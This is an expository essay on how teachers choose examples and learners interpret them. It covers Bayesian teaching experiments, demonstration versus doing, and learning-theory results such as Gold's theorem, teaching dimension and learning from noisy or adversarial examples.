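Gergely Csibra and György Gergely explain children's response to teaching differently. They argue that cues such as eye contact and the use of a child's name lead the child to expect knowledge that applies generally. Bonawitz and colleagues found that these cues weren't enough on their own, because children who received them in the interrupted lesson still explored. Children also didn't need to be the target of the cues, since overhearing another child's lesson had a similar effect to being taught directly. But the two accounts are compatible. Shafto and colleagues suggest that the cues could change the learner's prior, while the teacher's choice of examples changes the likelihood.

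### Rectangles, lines and causes

In the 2014 paper, Shafto and colleagues tested both equations in three experiments, each with a different kind of concept. They kept α at 1 throughout instead of adjusting it to fit people's answers.

In the experiment on rules, 18 students saw rectangles on a screen and chose two points to help someone else guess each rectangle. The computer marked every point as inside or outside. The equations predict that inside points will be in opposite corners and outside points just beyond an edge. After adjusting for area, 87 per cent of the students' inside points were in the corners and 97 per cent of their outside points were close to the rectangle.

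The students who had taught then guessed rectangles from points they believed a teacher had chosen, as did 26 students who had not taught. When both points were inside the rectangle, both groups drew it with the points near its corners. A control group of 29 students picked points themselves and then found out whether each point was inside, and they did not tend to draw rectangles this way. The control group also saw different points, so beliefs about teaching may not explain the whole difference.

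When a teacher uses example points to show where a rectangle is, a learner who ignores the teacher's intentions needs six points to be certain, two inside the rectangle and four outside. Learning theorists call this number the teaching dimension. A learner who considers why the teacher chose the points can make a strong guess from just two.

The experiment on prototypes (categories with typical and less typical members) gives cleaner evidence about learners. The researchers gave 28 students 27 cards, each with a line between 8 and 22 millimetres long, and asked them to choose three that would teach someone how the lengths varied. Most lines were medium, so a random choice would usually produce three medium ones. Nearly half the students picked a short, a medium and a long one, as the equations predict.

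Another 84 people saw three cards and judged whether lines of other lengths belonged to the same category. Some saw a set that one of the students had picked and others saw a random set. Whichever set they saw, the researchers told some people that a teacher had chosen the cards and others that the cards were random. People who thought a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of lengths, whether or not this was true. Those who thought so but saw random cards accepted the narrowest range. Random cards tend to leave out the extremes, so someone who thinks they were chosen to teach the category will underestimate how much the lengths vary.

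In the experiment on causes, students learned how three variables with made-up names affected one another. To teach this to someone else, thirty of them then chose two variables to switch on. Their choices correlated with the model's at 0.94 to 0.97, depending on the causal pattern, but each correlation is based on only six possible pairs.

As learners, the students had to interpret ambiguous lessons. Suppose a teacher switches on the same variable twice, and both times all three variables come on. That variable might cause both of the others directly, or it might start a chain in which each variable triggers the next. To teach a chain, the teacher would have done better to switch on the middle variable the second time and show that the first one stayed off. The repetition therefore suggests that the first variable causes both of the others directly, and students who thought they were learning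 from a teacher favoured this answer.

Across the experiments on rules and causes, students who had taught first showed all seven of the effects that the model predicts for learners, while those who hadn't showed only four. Shafto and colleagues suspect that reasoning back and forth between the teacher's and learner's perspectives takes a lot of effort, and that people who have taught can instead remember which examples a teacher would use. If so, the model describes beginners less well than it describes learners who already know the subject and how it is usually taught.

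### Showing and doing

Many lessons are ordinary tasks that someone performs with an audience in mind. A cook making dinner washes her hands after touching raw chicken, but if a beginner is watching, she may do it more conspicuously so that the beginner notices. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models this difference with the teacher's equation. The demonstrator wants an observer to work out the reward function, and chooses each path with probability proportional to the observer's resulting belief in the correct reward function, raised to the power α. The observer in this model thinks the demonstrator is just doing the task, so their reasoning about each other stops after one round.

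In one experiment, 59 people moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Some received a bonus for reaching the goal, and others received a bonus based on how well a partner did after watching them. There were often several routes of the same length, some of which looked at first as if they led to a different goal. For each of two goals, players whose bonus depended on a partner approached from the unambiguous side on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the other players. They did this even though entering the goal would reveal where it was, whichever route they took.

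Another 58 people played on a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles, where each colour was either safe or lost the player two points. Players who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Players who were demonstrating it went out of their way to cross several safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available. Some walked in loops between safe tiles. On average, demonstrators returned to a square 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the other players. Both groups won as many points, because the detours carried no penalty.

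Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour. It recovered the true rewards better from showing, even though it treats every path as an attempt to do the task. But the researchers had prevented it from assigning a positive reward to any tile except the goal. Otherwise, it might have inferred that players walked in loops because they liked the coloured tiles. A robot designed to interpret demonstrations as teaching could avoid this mistake without that restriction. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetitions and exaggerated movements in a demonstration have special significance only if both people understand that the demonstrator wants to convey something.

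### Whether teachers think about the learner

More recent studies suggest that the equations describe some teachers well but leave out part of what makes people good at teaching. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to teach sets of three short bead patterns by making a single ten-bead necklace that contained all three. If the two colours are written as 0 and 1, the necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain the patterns 000, 11 and 001. Under the model, 0000000111 is the better choice because only 13 wrong sets of patterns also fit it, compared with 46 for the other necklace. The model matched people's choices better than random selection among valid necklaces did.

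In a second experiment, 295 learners found more of the patterns in the model's necklaces than in random ones, and the most in necklaces made by people. Human teachers tended to set out the patterns one after another from left to right, so a learner could read them like a line of text. Adding this tendency to the model improved its fit.

However, the learners found only about one pattern in three on average, slightly fewer than a simulated learner who assumed that the teacher had picked a valid necklace at random. They clearly benefited from better examples, but there is no evidence in the results that reasoning about why the teacher chose those examples helped them further.

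Not every teacher thinks about what the learner knows. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that the researchers had tried on people the year before. A learner travels through a network, collecting points at each stop, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the learner's route and reveals one connection. The best teachers work out from the route which connections the learner must be missing. Others use a rule of thumb, such as revealing the connection between the stops with the most points, even if the learner may already know it. People's scores formed two clusters, which fits a mixture of these approaches. People taught better after practising a version in which they also marked connections the learner might not know.

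Most of the language models in the 2026 study, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made choices closer to those of the teacher who reasons about the learner. The extra step didn't reliably help them, and some taught worse after it, even though they marked plausible connections. This kind of teacher model describes which connections a teacher reveals, so a good fit doesn't show how a language model makes its choice.

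A learner can also help a teacher who has misjudged what the learner knows. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) describes a learning program that estimates what its human teacher believes about it and adapts its feedback to correct any mistakes in that belief. People gave this program more informative examples and tended to need fewer of them, though the lessons didn't take clearly less time.

### When a lesson misleads

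When a teacher leaves something out, learners who take her silence to mean there is nothing more to find will be wrong. In the museum, the experimenter knew all four functions but deliberately showed only one, so the children's reasoning led them to miss the others. Bonawitz and colleagues note that a teacher who doesn't know everything about a subject can have the same effect unintentionally, and suggest letting learners explore first in such cases. Even a teacher who demonstrates everything he knows may discourage a child from finding something nobody knows yet. Children can learn to distrust teachers who omit things, but only after they discover an omission.

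Ordinary schoolwork may contain omissions like this. Shafto and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Nicole McNeil on how children learn the equals sign. Early arithmetic problems are usually written as 2 + 1 = 3 and rarely as 3 = 2 + 1, although both are correct. A child who assumes her teacher chose varied and representative examples can reasonably conclude that the sign only comes before an answer.

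A lesson also depends on the teacher knowing what the learner believes and can perceive. This is difficult with a whole class, and *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (2025) notes that Bayesian models of teaching usually cover one teacher and one learner. An example that makes the idea clear to one pupil may leave another with a misconception the teacher never considered. In the teaching game in *Show or Tell?*, differences in what teacher and learner could perceive harmed verbal explanations more than demonstrations, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuances.

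The equations also assume that the teacher knows the answer. Jog and Loh (2020), in *Teaching and learning in uncertainty*, study a teacher who is still learning it. The answer is either yes or no. At each step he makes an observation that is sometimes wrong, then sends the student a yes or no, which noise sometimes reverses. He can pass on each observation as it comes, or send his best guess from everything he has seen so far. The student believes whichever answer she has heard more often.

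A teacher who sends his best guess each time can slow the student down, even though this seems more helpful than passing on his observations. Suppose the right answer is yes, his first five observations are no, no, yes, yes, yes, and noise reverses none of his messages. If he passes the observations on unchanged, she hears three yeses and two noes and gets it right. If he sends his best guess, he sends no three times, is undecided after the fourth observation, and sends yes only after the fifth. She hears at least three noes and gets it wrong. His early errors influence several messages, but she counts each message as separate evidence.

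Jog and Loh find that when there is little noise, the student learns faster in the long run from raw observations than from the informant's best guesses. If noise reverses more than about 15 per cent of the messages, best guesses are better however unreliable the informant's own observations are, because hearing a good guess many times protects the student against the noise. She can also avoid most of the problem of poor early guesses by counting only later ones, when he has had time to learn. With a suitable cut-off, best guesses are better except when there is very little noise. If the answer is instead a quantity on a continuous scale and the errors follow a bell curve, the student learns fastest when the informant passes on every observation and she takes the average.

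## True examples chosen by an adversary, by chance or by a teacher

We can use learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many examples a learner needs, to measure how much a learner gains from a helpful teacher. We can keep the lesson the same and every example true, and change only who chooses the examples.

### Finding a threshold

Suppose a machine has a dial that runs from 0 to 1, and the machine is on at every setting from some unknown threshold t upwards. Each example gives a setting and whether the machine is on or off there. The learner wants to know t to within 0.01.

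A teacher who knows the threshold t can show the learner that the machine is off at t − 0.005 and on at t + 0.005. Any threshold that fits both examples is close enough. A learner who experiments on her own can try 0.5, then the middle of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on. After seven trials, the remaining interval is 1/128 wide, or about 0.008.

If the settings come up at random, she has to wait for a useful one. Suppose she always guesses the lowest setting at which she has seen the machine on. Her guess is good enough once she has seen an example less than 0.01 above t. The chance that none of n examples falls in this range is 0.99 to the power n, or roughly exp(−0.01n). It drops to 5 per cent when n = ln 20 / 0.01, which is about 300. She could halve the number of examples needed by guessing the midpoint between the highest "off" and the lowest "on", but the number would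 still grow tenfold with each extra decimal place of accuracy.

An adversary can prevent her from ever locating the threshold precisely, even if he shows her only true examples. If t is 0.5, he can show only settings below 0.1 and above 0.9, and she will only ever learn that the threshold lies between the two groups.

| Who chooses the examples | Needed to find t within 0.01 | Needed to find t within 0.0001 |
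|---|---|---|
| A teacher | 2 | 2 |
| The learner, by halving the interval | 7 | 14 |
| Chance (for 95 per cent confidence) | about 300 | about 30,000 |
| An adversary | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Here the learner gets most of the improvement over random examples by choosing her own, and a teacher saves her only a few more examples. She doesn't have to trust the teacher, or even know she has one, because his two examples rule out every bad answer by themselves. Her assumptions about how the examples were chosen matter more when they leave several answers open.

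### Gold's theorem

If the adversary had to show every decimal setting eventually, he couldn't hide the threshold for ever, but he could delay revealing it for as long as he liked. E. Mark Gold's 1967 model of language learning gives the source of the examples this kind of freedom.

In Gold's model, a language is a set of strings, and the learner starts with a list of candidate languages. She hears strings from one of these languages, one at a time, and guesses the language after each string. Nobody tells her whether her guess is right or gives her examples of strings that don't belong. She identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point on, all her guesses are right, though she needn't know when she has reached that point. Her method has to work for every candidate and every order of presentation, with or without repetitions, as long as each string in the language turns up eventually.

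For some lists of candidates, no method can do this. Suppose the candidates are every finite set of the strings "ha", "haha", "hahaha" and so on, plus the infinite language that contains them all, and suppose a learner can identify all the finite languages. The adversary says "ha" over and over. This is a complete presentation of the language whose only string is "ha", so she must eventually guess that language. He then adds "haha" and repeats the two strings until she guesses the language containing only those two. Then he adds "hahaha", and so on without end. He eventually says every string, so he has given a proper presentation of the infinite language, but she has returned to a finite guess infinitely many times and so never settles on the infinite one.

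The same argument covers much more familiar classes, such as the regular languages, which are those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. This class includes all the languages in this example, so no learner can identify every regular language in Gold's model either.

Gold required the learner to succeed on every order of presentation, so she cannot rely on any knowledge of how speakers choose what to say. "The adversary" is a name for whoever picks the worst order, but nobody in the model has to be hostile. The order in the proof depends on her guesses, but anyone who knows her method can calculate those guesses in advance, so in principle she could hear the same sequence by accident.

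Gold's abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, defines the learning problem as a class of languages "together with a method of presenting information to the learner". A small change to that method can make an impossible problem easy. Suppose the learner knows that the speaker never repeats a string until he has said every string in the language. She can then guess the infinite language until she hears a repetition, and after that guess the set of strings she has heard. This identifies every candidate in the "ha" example, although the speaker isn't trying to teach her anything.

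Some theorists argue that children must be born with knowledge specific to language, because nobody gives them enough evidence about what is ungrammatical. Johnson (2004) notes that many people see Gold's theorem as the mathematical form of this argument, though views differ about what it shows. The theorem doesn't cover a child whose parents choose their sentences in a predictable way that the child can make use of.

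### Sentences drawn at random

In *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, Horning (1969) replaced the adversary with chance. Each of his grammars specifies which sentences are allowed and how often each one occurs, and the learner hears sentences drawn independently at random from the true grammar. She starts with a prior probability for every grammar, updates by Bayes' rule, and guesses the grammar with the highest posterior probability.

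She can find the most probable grammar without checking infinitely many. She goes through them roughly in order of their priors, starting with the highest, until she finds one that could have produced everything she has heard, and multiplies its prior by its likelihood. A likelihood is never greater than 1, so a grammar whose prior is smaller than this product can't be the most probable, and she can stop when only such grammars are left.

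One of Horning's examples uses ten strings: b, bb, aa, baa, aba, baba, abba, bbaba, bbaa and aabb. Every string has an even number of a's (counting zero as even). One grammar that fits them allows any string of a's and b's, and another allows only strings with an even number of a's. The permissive grammar is simpler, and in Horning's scheme it starts out 256 times as probable. But it has four equally likely options at each step, while the stricter grammar has three. The ten strings contain 32 letters, so they are (4/3) to the power 32, or about 10,000, times as probable under the stricter grammar. After hearing them, the learner considers the stricter grammar about 40 times as probable as the permissive one.

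She infers, without being told, that an odd number of a's is wrong, because a random speaker of the permissive language would probably have used an odd number by now. A learner who might be facing an adversary can't draw this conclusion, because the adversary could have picked the same ten strings from the permissive language on purpose.

Horning proved that, given enough sentences, the probability of a wrong guess falls below any chosen level. The misleading orders in Gold's proof, which Horning calls "perverse", can still occur, but their total probability shrinks towards zero. He considered independence the strongest of his assumptions, and noted that the result holds without it as long as each sentence's frequency settles at the right value.

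The search still took a lot of computation, because the number of grammars to consider grows exponentially with their complexity. Horning estimated that several hundred to a few thousand grammars are at least as simple as the one for even numbers of a's, though only about 20 of them fit the ten strings.

A random draw from a language depends on what the language is, unlike the Paris tourist's random choice of café, which was no evidence about the coffee. Horning's learner knows how the draw depends on the language, and Dana Angluin showed in 1988 that the learner needs this knowledge. If the sentences may come from any probability distribution, random sampling lets a learner identify no more classes of languages than Gold's model does, because the speaker might use some valid sentences so rarely that their absence is no evidence against them. Random sampling therefore helps a learner who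 has a usable action likelihood, even if the source is only a machine that draws sentences at random.

### Producing sentences without identifying the language

A learner may not need to know which language she is hearing. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) keeps Gold's adversary but changes the task. After each string, the learner has to produce one she hasn't heard, and she succeeds if, from some point on, everything she produces belongs to the language. The candidate languages must all be infinite, so that she never runs out of new strings. The paper proves that she can succeed with any set of candidates that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, including the regular languages.

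Suppose there are two candidate languages, one containing every string and the other containing only strings of even length. An adversary can present strings of even length for as long as he likes, so no fixed number of examples is enough for the learner to name the right language. But she can produce new, correct strings immediately, because every string of even length is in both languages.

When there are infinitely many candidates, the learner needs a more careful method, which *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises. After hearing n strings, she considers the candidates that contain everything she has heard, and builds a chain in which each language lies inside all the ones before it. She produces a new string from the last language in the chain that is among the first n on her list. Eventually the true language joins the chain permanently. After that, the language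 she uses is either the true one or a part of it, so her strings are correct even though she never finds out which language in the chain is the true one.

A generator can succeed even if its output is very narrow. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* that a machine that produced only "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would count as a successful generator of English. They also describe a stronger result by Kleinberg and Wei, whose generator eventually covers at least an eighth of the true language, measured along a fixed ordering of its strings.

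These results weaken the claim that it is very difficult to learn from someone who might be malicious. A learner with a modest goal can reach it without knowing anything about the source's motives, provided that the source tells the truth and eventually gives every example. Even these two conditions are stronger than necessary. Mehrotra and colleagues report that Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang proved that the adversary may permanently hide any strings, as long as infinitely many remain. Raman and Raman (2025), in *Generation from Noisy Examples*, allowed the adversary to insert a finite number of false strings. Mehrotra and colleagues found that the learner can still succeed with infinitely many false strings if their share of the total shrinks to zero, but that the goal becomes impossible for some lists of candidates if it doesn't.

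None of these guarantees sets a deadline for the learner to succeed. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) studies learners who must succeed by a time that doesn't depend on the order of the strings. A single false string makes this impossible for some classes that would otherwise be learnable, though these classes are too large to list as 1, 2, 3 and so on. Surprisingly, adding any finite number of false strings after the first does no more harm.

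Bad data also makes it harder to cover a reasonable share of the language. Mehrotra and colleagues proved that for some lists this is impossible if the false strings never stop, however rare they are. It becomes possible again if the share of false strings still shrinks to zero and the source can't present hard examples long before easy ones. The researchers compare this restriction to a curriculum that starts with simple material. Even with the restriction, identifying the language remains largely impossible.

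### How many examples a teacher needs

A teacher can choose the most useful examples instead of the least useful ones. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure how many he needs. A concept divides items into positive and negative ones, as the threshold divides the settings of the dial. For each concept in a class, one finds the smallest set of labelled examples that rules out every other concept in the class. The teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these sets:

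TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of (the fewest examples that only c fits).

The corresponding measure for random examples is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of items that the concepts in the class can label in every possible way. The machine can be on or off at any single setting of the dial, but if it is on at the lower of two settings, it can't be off at the higher one, so the thresholds have a VC dimension of 1. For a given accuracy and confidence, a class with a higher VC dimension generally requires more random examples.

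The teaching dimension can be larger than the VC dimension. Imagine n boxes, at most one of which contains a prize. The class has n + 1 concepts: the prize is in the first box, or the second, and so on, or there is no prize. Its VC dimension is 1, because no concept puts prizes in two boxes. If there is a prize, the teacher only has to open the box that contains it. But if there is no prize, he has to open all n boxes, because a learner who only rules out what the examples contradict will think the prize could be in any box that is still closed. The teaching dimension is therefore n.

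Random examples seem to do better here partly because the standard is lower. VC dimension governs how many examples a learner needs to be approximately right with high probability, while a teacher's examples must rule out every wrong answer. After opening about 300 random boxes and finding them all empty, the learner could be 95 per cent confident that "no prize" is right for at least 99 per cent of boxes drawn the same way, but she still would not know that there was no prize.

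Goldman and Kearns also give a class in which the teacher has the advantage. It can have, for example, 1,024 concepts, each with one item that only it labels positive. On ten further items, each concept's labels spell out its number in binary. Those ten items can have any combination of labels, so the VC dimension is 10, but the teacher can identify any concept by showing its unique positive item.

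### Helpfulness without secret codes

If the learner knows that the teacher is helpful, he doesn't have to open every box to show her that there is no prize. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) explains that a helpful teacher would have shown her the prize if there had been one. When he opens a single empty box, she can therefore conclude that all of them are empty. With 1,000 boxes, he needs one example instead of 1,000. The inference is the same as the one about Tim and the squeaky toy, except that here she can be certain.

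Zilles and colleagues give a second example. Items have four features, written as 0 or 1, and a rule requires some of the features to have particular values. The teacher shows that 0100 and 0111 are both positive. The rule might require only that the second digit be 1, or it might require nothing. But they expect most people to conclude that the first digit must be 0 and the second must be 1, because a helpful teacher would have varied any digit that didn't matter. If teacher and learner both reason this way, two examples are enough for any rule of this kind, however many features there are. For a learner who relies on consistency alone, the teaching dimension with m features is 2 to the power m, which is 1,024 when m is 10.

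If a teacher and learner could agree on anything in advance, one example would often be enough for trivial reasons. They could number the concepts and the items, and let item 5 stand for concept 5, whatever the item's label. Learning theorists call this collusion or a coding trick. A human teacher and a machine would have trouble using such a code, since they may not represent the concepts the same way. We also learn nothing from it about which examples are good.

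Goldman and Kearns prevent coding tricks by requiring the examples to work on every learner whose conclusions fit them. This also rules out the sensible inference about the empty boxes. In 1996, Goldman and Mathias proposed a looser criterion, which requires the learner to reach the same conclusion if someone adds more true examples to the teacher's. The secret code fails this test, because once someone adds item 6, the learner can't tell whether the teacher meant concept 5 or concept 6. The inference about the boxes passes, because opening more empty boxes only confirms it.

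Recursive teaching, which Zilles and colleagues introduced, meets this criterion. The teacher and learner each find the concepts that are easiest to teach in the class and set them aside. They then do the same with the remaining concepts, which only have to be distinguished from one another, and continue until none are left. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples that any stage requires. In the boxes example, the first stage covers all the concepts with a prize, each of which takes one example. "No prize" is then the only concept left, so it needs no examples.

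The same procedure reduces the two examples for the threshold to one, if the dial has a finite number of settings. "Always on" and "never on" are the easiest concepts, since one example at the lowest or highest setting is enough to teach them. Once they are removed, the thresholds next to them become just as easy, and so on towards the middle. Teacher and learner don't have to agree on an order beforehand, because the order follows from the class. But they have to consider the same class and carry out the same reasoning.

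Non-clashing teaching can work with even fewer examples. Each concept has its own teaching set, and for any two concepts, at least one example in their two sets must have a different label under each. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, note that no other method that teaches with a single batch of examples and meets the Goldman–Mathias criterion needs fewer. The learner looks for a concept that fits every example she has seen and whose whole teaching set is among them. Only one concept can qualify, because if two did, both would fit all the examples in both teaching sets, which the rule forbids. She must know which teaching set belongs to which concept, so this method requires more shared knowledge than a general belief that the teacher is helpful.

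Mathematicians don't yet know exactly how these measures relate to learning from random examples. Khazaliya and Kuske (October 2026) say it is still unknown whether the non-clashing teaching dimension can ever exceed the VC dimension. They proved that it can't for one family of classes, in which each concept is a point in a planar network together with its neighbours. Liu and Li (2026) offered a general proof in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, but one of its steps can't be right. That step would imply that the recursive teaching dimension never exceeds the VC dimension either. Simon (2025), in *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs*, cites a class in which the recursive teaching dimension is at least five thirds of the VC dimension. Simon also reports that the recursive teaching dimension is at most proportional to the square of the VC dimension,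 but no one yet knows whether it is always at most some fixed multiple of the VC dimension.

### When teaching is hard

In *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, Servedio (2001) proved that the teaching dimension, the number of examples an ideal teacher may need, can grow exponentially for short rules built only from "and" and "or".

For example, suppose 20 couples are invited to a party, which goes ahead if both members of at least one couple come. It doesn't go ahead if exactly one person from each couple comes, and there are 2 to the power 20, or just over a million, guest lists of this kind. For each of these lists, there is a slightly longer rule that adds "or if these twenty people come". The longer rule differs from the original only on that list, because adding anyone else would complete a couple and the party would go ahead anyway. A teacher who has to rule out every such exception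 must therefore show all of the lists. But if the learner knows that she should choose the narrowest "and/or" rule that fits, the teacher can show her just 20 lists, each with a single couple on it.

Good examples can also be hard to find. Each example rules out some of the rival concepts, and the teacher wants the smallest set of examples that rules out all of them. Goldman and Kearns showed that finding this set is the same as a classic problem, minimum set cover, which has no known algorithm that is fast in general. If the teacher can list all the rivals, he can get reasonably close to the smallest set by repeatedly picking the example that rules out the most remaining rivals. Servedio showed that for a fairly simple class of concepts, the regions where two half-spaces overlap, even calculating the size of the smallest set is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems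 with no known efficient algorithm.

Reasoning about the learner doesn't remove this difficulty. Khazaliya and Kuske proved that two examples per concept are always enough for non-clashing teaching of the class of all neighbourhoods in a planar network. But if the class contains only some of those neighbourhoods, deciding whether one example per concept is enough is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the same family. A helpful teacher can therefore save the learner many examples by doing a lot of computation himself, but a teacher with limited time may have to settle for a good lesson rather than the best one.

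### A learner with a model of its teacher

Most of the classes above are finite, and the learner can consider every concept in them. Many machine-learning programs instead adjust a set of numbers, called parameters, a little at a time. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a program of this kind that takes account of why its teacher chose an example.

At each step, the teacher looks at a random batch of 20 examples and picks the one that should bring an ordinary learner closest to the right answer. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters to reduce its error on that example. The teacher-aware learner also adjusts them in the direction that makes the teacher's choice more understandable, given the examples he passed over:

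new parameters = old parameters − η g(chosen) − 2βη² (g(chosen) − average g).

Here g is the direction in which the learner's error on an example increases fastest, and η is the size of the step. The average is over the whole batch, with more weight on examples the learner thinks the teacher was likely to pick. As in softmax choice, β is how strongly the learner believes the teacher prefers helpful examples. When β is 0, the last term disappears and the learner behaves like an ordinary learner.

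The researchers tested the method on tasks including recognising images, simplifying equations and inferring the rewards on a map. Within 2,000 steps, the teacher-aware learner had settled on an answer, while an ordinary learner with the same kind of teacher had made only limited progress on most tasks. The teacher-aware learner had an advantage even when it saw just one of the examples that the teacher had rejected.

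Yuan and colleagues also asked people to teach the program which tiles on a small map were good, bad or neutral. At each step, a person saw ten arrows and picked the most helpful one. The teacher-aware learner did better than the ordinary one on every map, but not as well as it did with the artificial teacher. It used a model of that artificial teacher, and people don't choose in quite the same way.

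The program could also learn from a truthful but unhelpful teacher. In one experiment, the teacher always picked the least useful example in the batch. An ordinary learner barely improved, but a learner that modelled the teacher correctly, with β below zero, still learned effectively. The dial shows the same effect more simply. Suppose an informant can reveal what the machine does at either 0.1 or 0.9, and he reveals that it is on at 0.9. Taken at face value, this means only that the threshold is no higher than 0.9. If the learner knows that he always picks the setting closer to the threshold, she can conclude that the threshold is above 0.5, or below 0.5 if she knows that he always picks the farther one.

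In both cases, the researchers gave the program the right kind of model, so it didn't have to work out whether the teacher was helpful. When they paired the learner that expected a helpful teacher with one who picked examples at random, its extra reasoning didn't help. They think it read too much into random choices. A learner can make the same mistake with the dial. If the informant picks between 0.1 and 0.9 by tossing a coin, but the learner believes he always picks the one closer to the threshold, she will rule out every threshold below 0.5 when she hears that the machine is on at 0.9. If all thresholds were equally likely at the start, she will have ruled out the right answer five times out of nine.

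## What mistakes, lies and conflicting interests cost the learner

A learner who hears only true statements never has to rule out the right answer. She loses this safeguard when an informant makes mistakes or lies. The damage depends on how often he says something false and on whether she can predict when he will.

### A yes-or-no informant

Take a learner who thinks a café is equally likely to be good or bad, and who asks someone which it is. He answers correctly with probability p, whatever the truth is. In information theory, one bit is the amount of information that settles a question like hers. His answer conveys

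1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) measures the uncertainty she has left after hearing him.

| p | Her belief that the café is good if he says yes | Bits conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who answers yes-or-no questions correctly nine times out of ten gives the learner only about half the information she needs, because she doesn't know which answers are wrong. A consistent liar is as useful to her as someone who is always right, because she only has to reverse his answers. He must know the right answers to be wrong every time.

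A learner loses information when she doesn't know whether the person she is talking to is truthful. If half the people in town always tell the truth and the other half always lie, she learns nothing from a stranger's first answer. But if she first asks him something she already knows, each answer after that gives her a full bit of information. This method works best when the informant isn't trying to defeat it, because one who wants to mislead her can answer the test question truthfully and lie about the question that matters.

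### Random mistakes

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a new customs official who wants a rule for recognising smugglers by sight. During her training, she searches every traveller's luggage to find out who is a smuggler. Sometimes the search misses hidden contraband, and sometimes an innocent traveller has someone else's contraband in his bag. In their model, random noise reverses each label independently with probability η, which is less than 1/2.

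If the official insists on a rule that fits every case, a single wrong label can eliminate the right one. She should instead choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. If a rule is wrong about a share d of travellers, it disagrees with a label either because the rule is wrong and the label is right, or because the rule is right and the label is wrong. The total probability is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

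The right rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the labels, and every other rule disagrees with more. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, describes this as preserving the order of the hypotheses. With enough examples, the right rule disagrees with the fewest labels in the sample.

Noise does shrink the right rule's lead over wrong ones, however. When 10 per cent of labels are wrong, the right rule disagrees with 10 per cent of them, and a rule that is wrong about one traveller in twenty disagrees with 14 per cent. When 40 per cent are wrong, the figures are 40 and 41 per cent. The lead is proportional to 1 − 2η, where η is the fraction of labels that are wrong, and a difference half as large takes about four times as many examples to detect. Random noise therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by about 1/(1 − 2η)², which is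 1.6 when η is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.4 and 100 when it is 0.45. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives the standard guarantee with this factor, and *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that even a quantum computer learning from noisy examples can't avoid it.

The official doesn't need to know the noise rate η in advance. The right rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, so the lowest disagreement rate among all the rules estimates η. Angluin and Laird's method starts with the guess that η is below 1/4, checks this against some examples, and if the check fails, tries 3/8, 7/16 and so on. It assumes only that η is less than 1/2. If most of the labels were wrong, they would fit the opposite of the right rule better, as a consistent liar's answers do.

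Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take a lot of computation. Angluin and Laird proved that the problem is NP-complete even for rules that just require certain features to be present. For a broader class of rules built from short clauses, they found a fast method that tests each clause separately. The rule it produces may not have the fewest disagreements, but it is probably close to the true rule.

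Random noise also makes a short lesson unreliable. With the dial from the previous section, a teacher needed only two examples, one just below the threshold and one just above. If each label has a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, there is an 18 per cent chance that exactly one of the two is wrong, and the learner will look for the threshold in the wrong place. But if the teacher shows each setting five times and the learner goes by the majority, she gets both right 98 per cent of the time. Ten examples are still far fewer than the 300 or so she would need if the settings were chosen at random, even without noise.

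All this depends on every example being equally likely to be mislabelled. Angluin and Laird give a case where this isn't so, retold here with mushrooms. Suppose 90 per cent of the mushrooms in a wood are brown, the rest are red, and all of them are edible. An informant mislabels 48 per cent of the brown ones and 60 per cent of the red ones. He is right slightly more often than not, but the true rule, "all are edible", disagrees with 49.2 per cent of his labels, while the rule "only the brown ones are edible" disagrees with 47.2 per cent. The more mushrooms he labels, the surer the learner will be of the wrong rule. The informant means no harm, but he is usually wrong about the red mushrooms, and the learner has assumed that his mistakes have no pattern.

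### Malicious mistakes

An adversary can create a pattern like this on purpose. With malicious noise, most examples are still random and correct, but each one has a probability η of falling into the hands of an adversary, who can replace it with any item and any label. He knows the truth and the learner's method. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that if a learner wants an error rate below ε, she can succeed only if η is less than ε/(1 + ε), no matter how many examples she sees. Put the other way round, her guaranteed error can't be lower than

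η / (1 − η).

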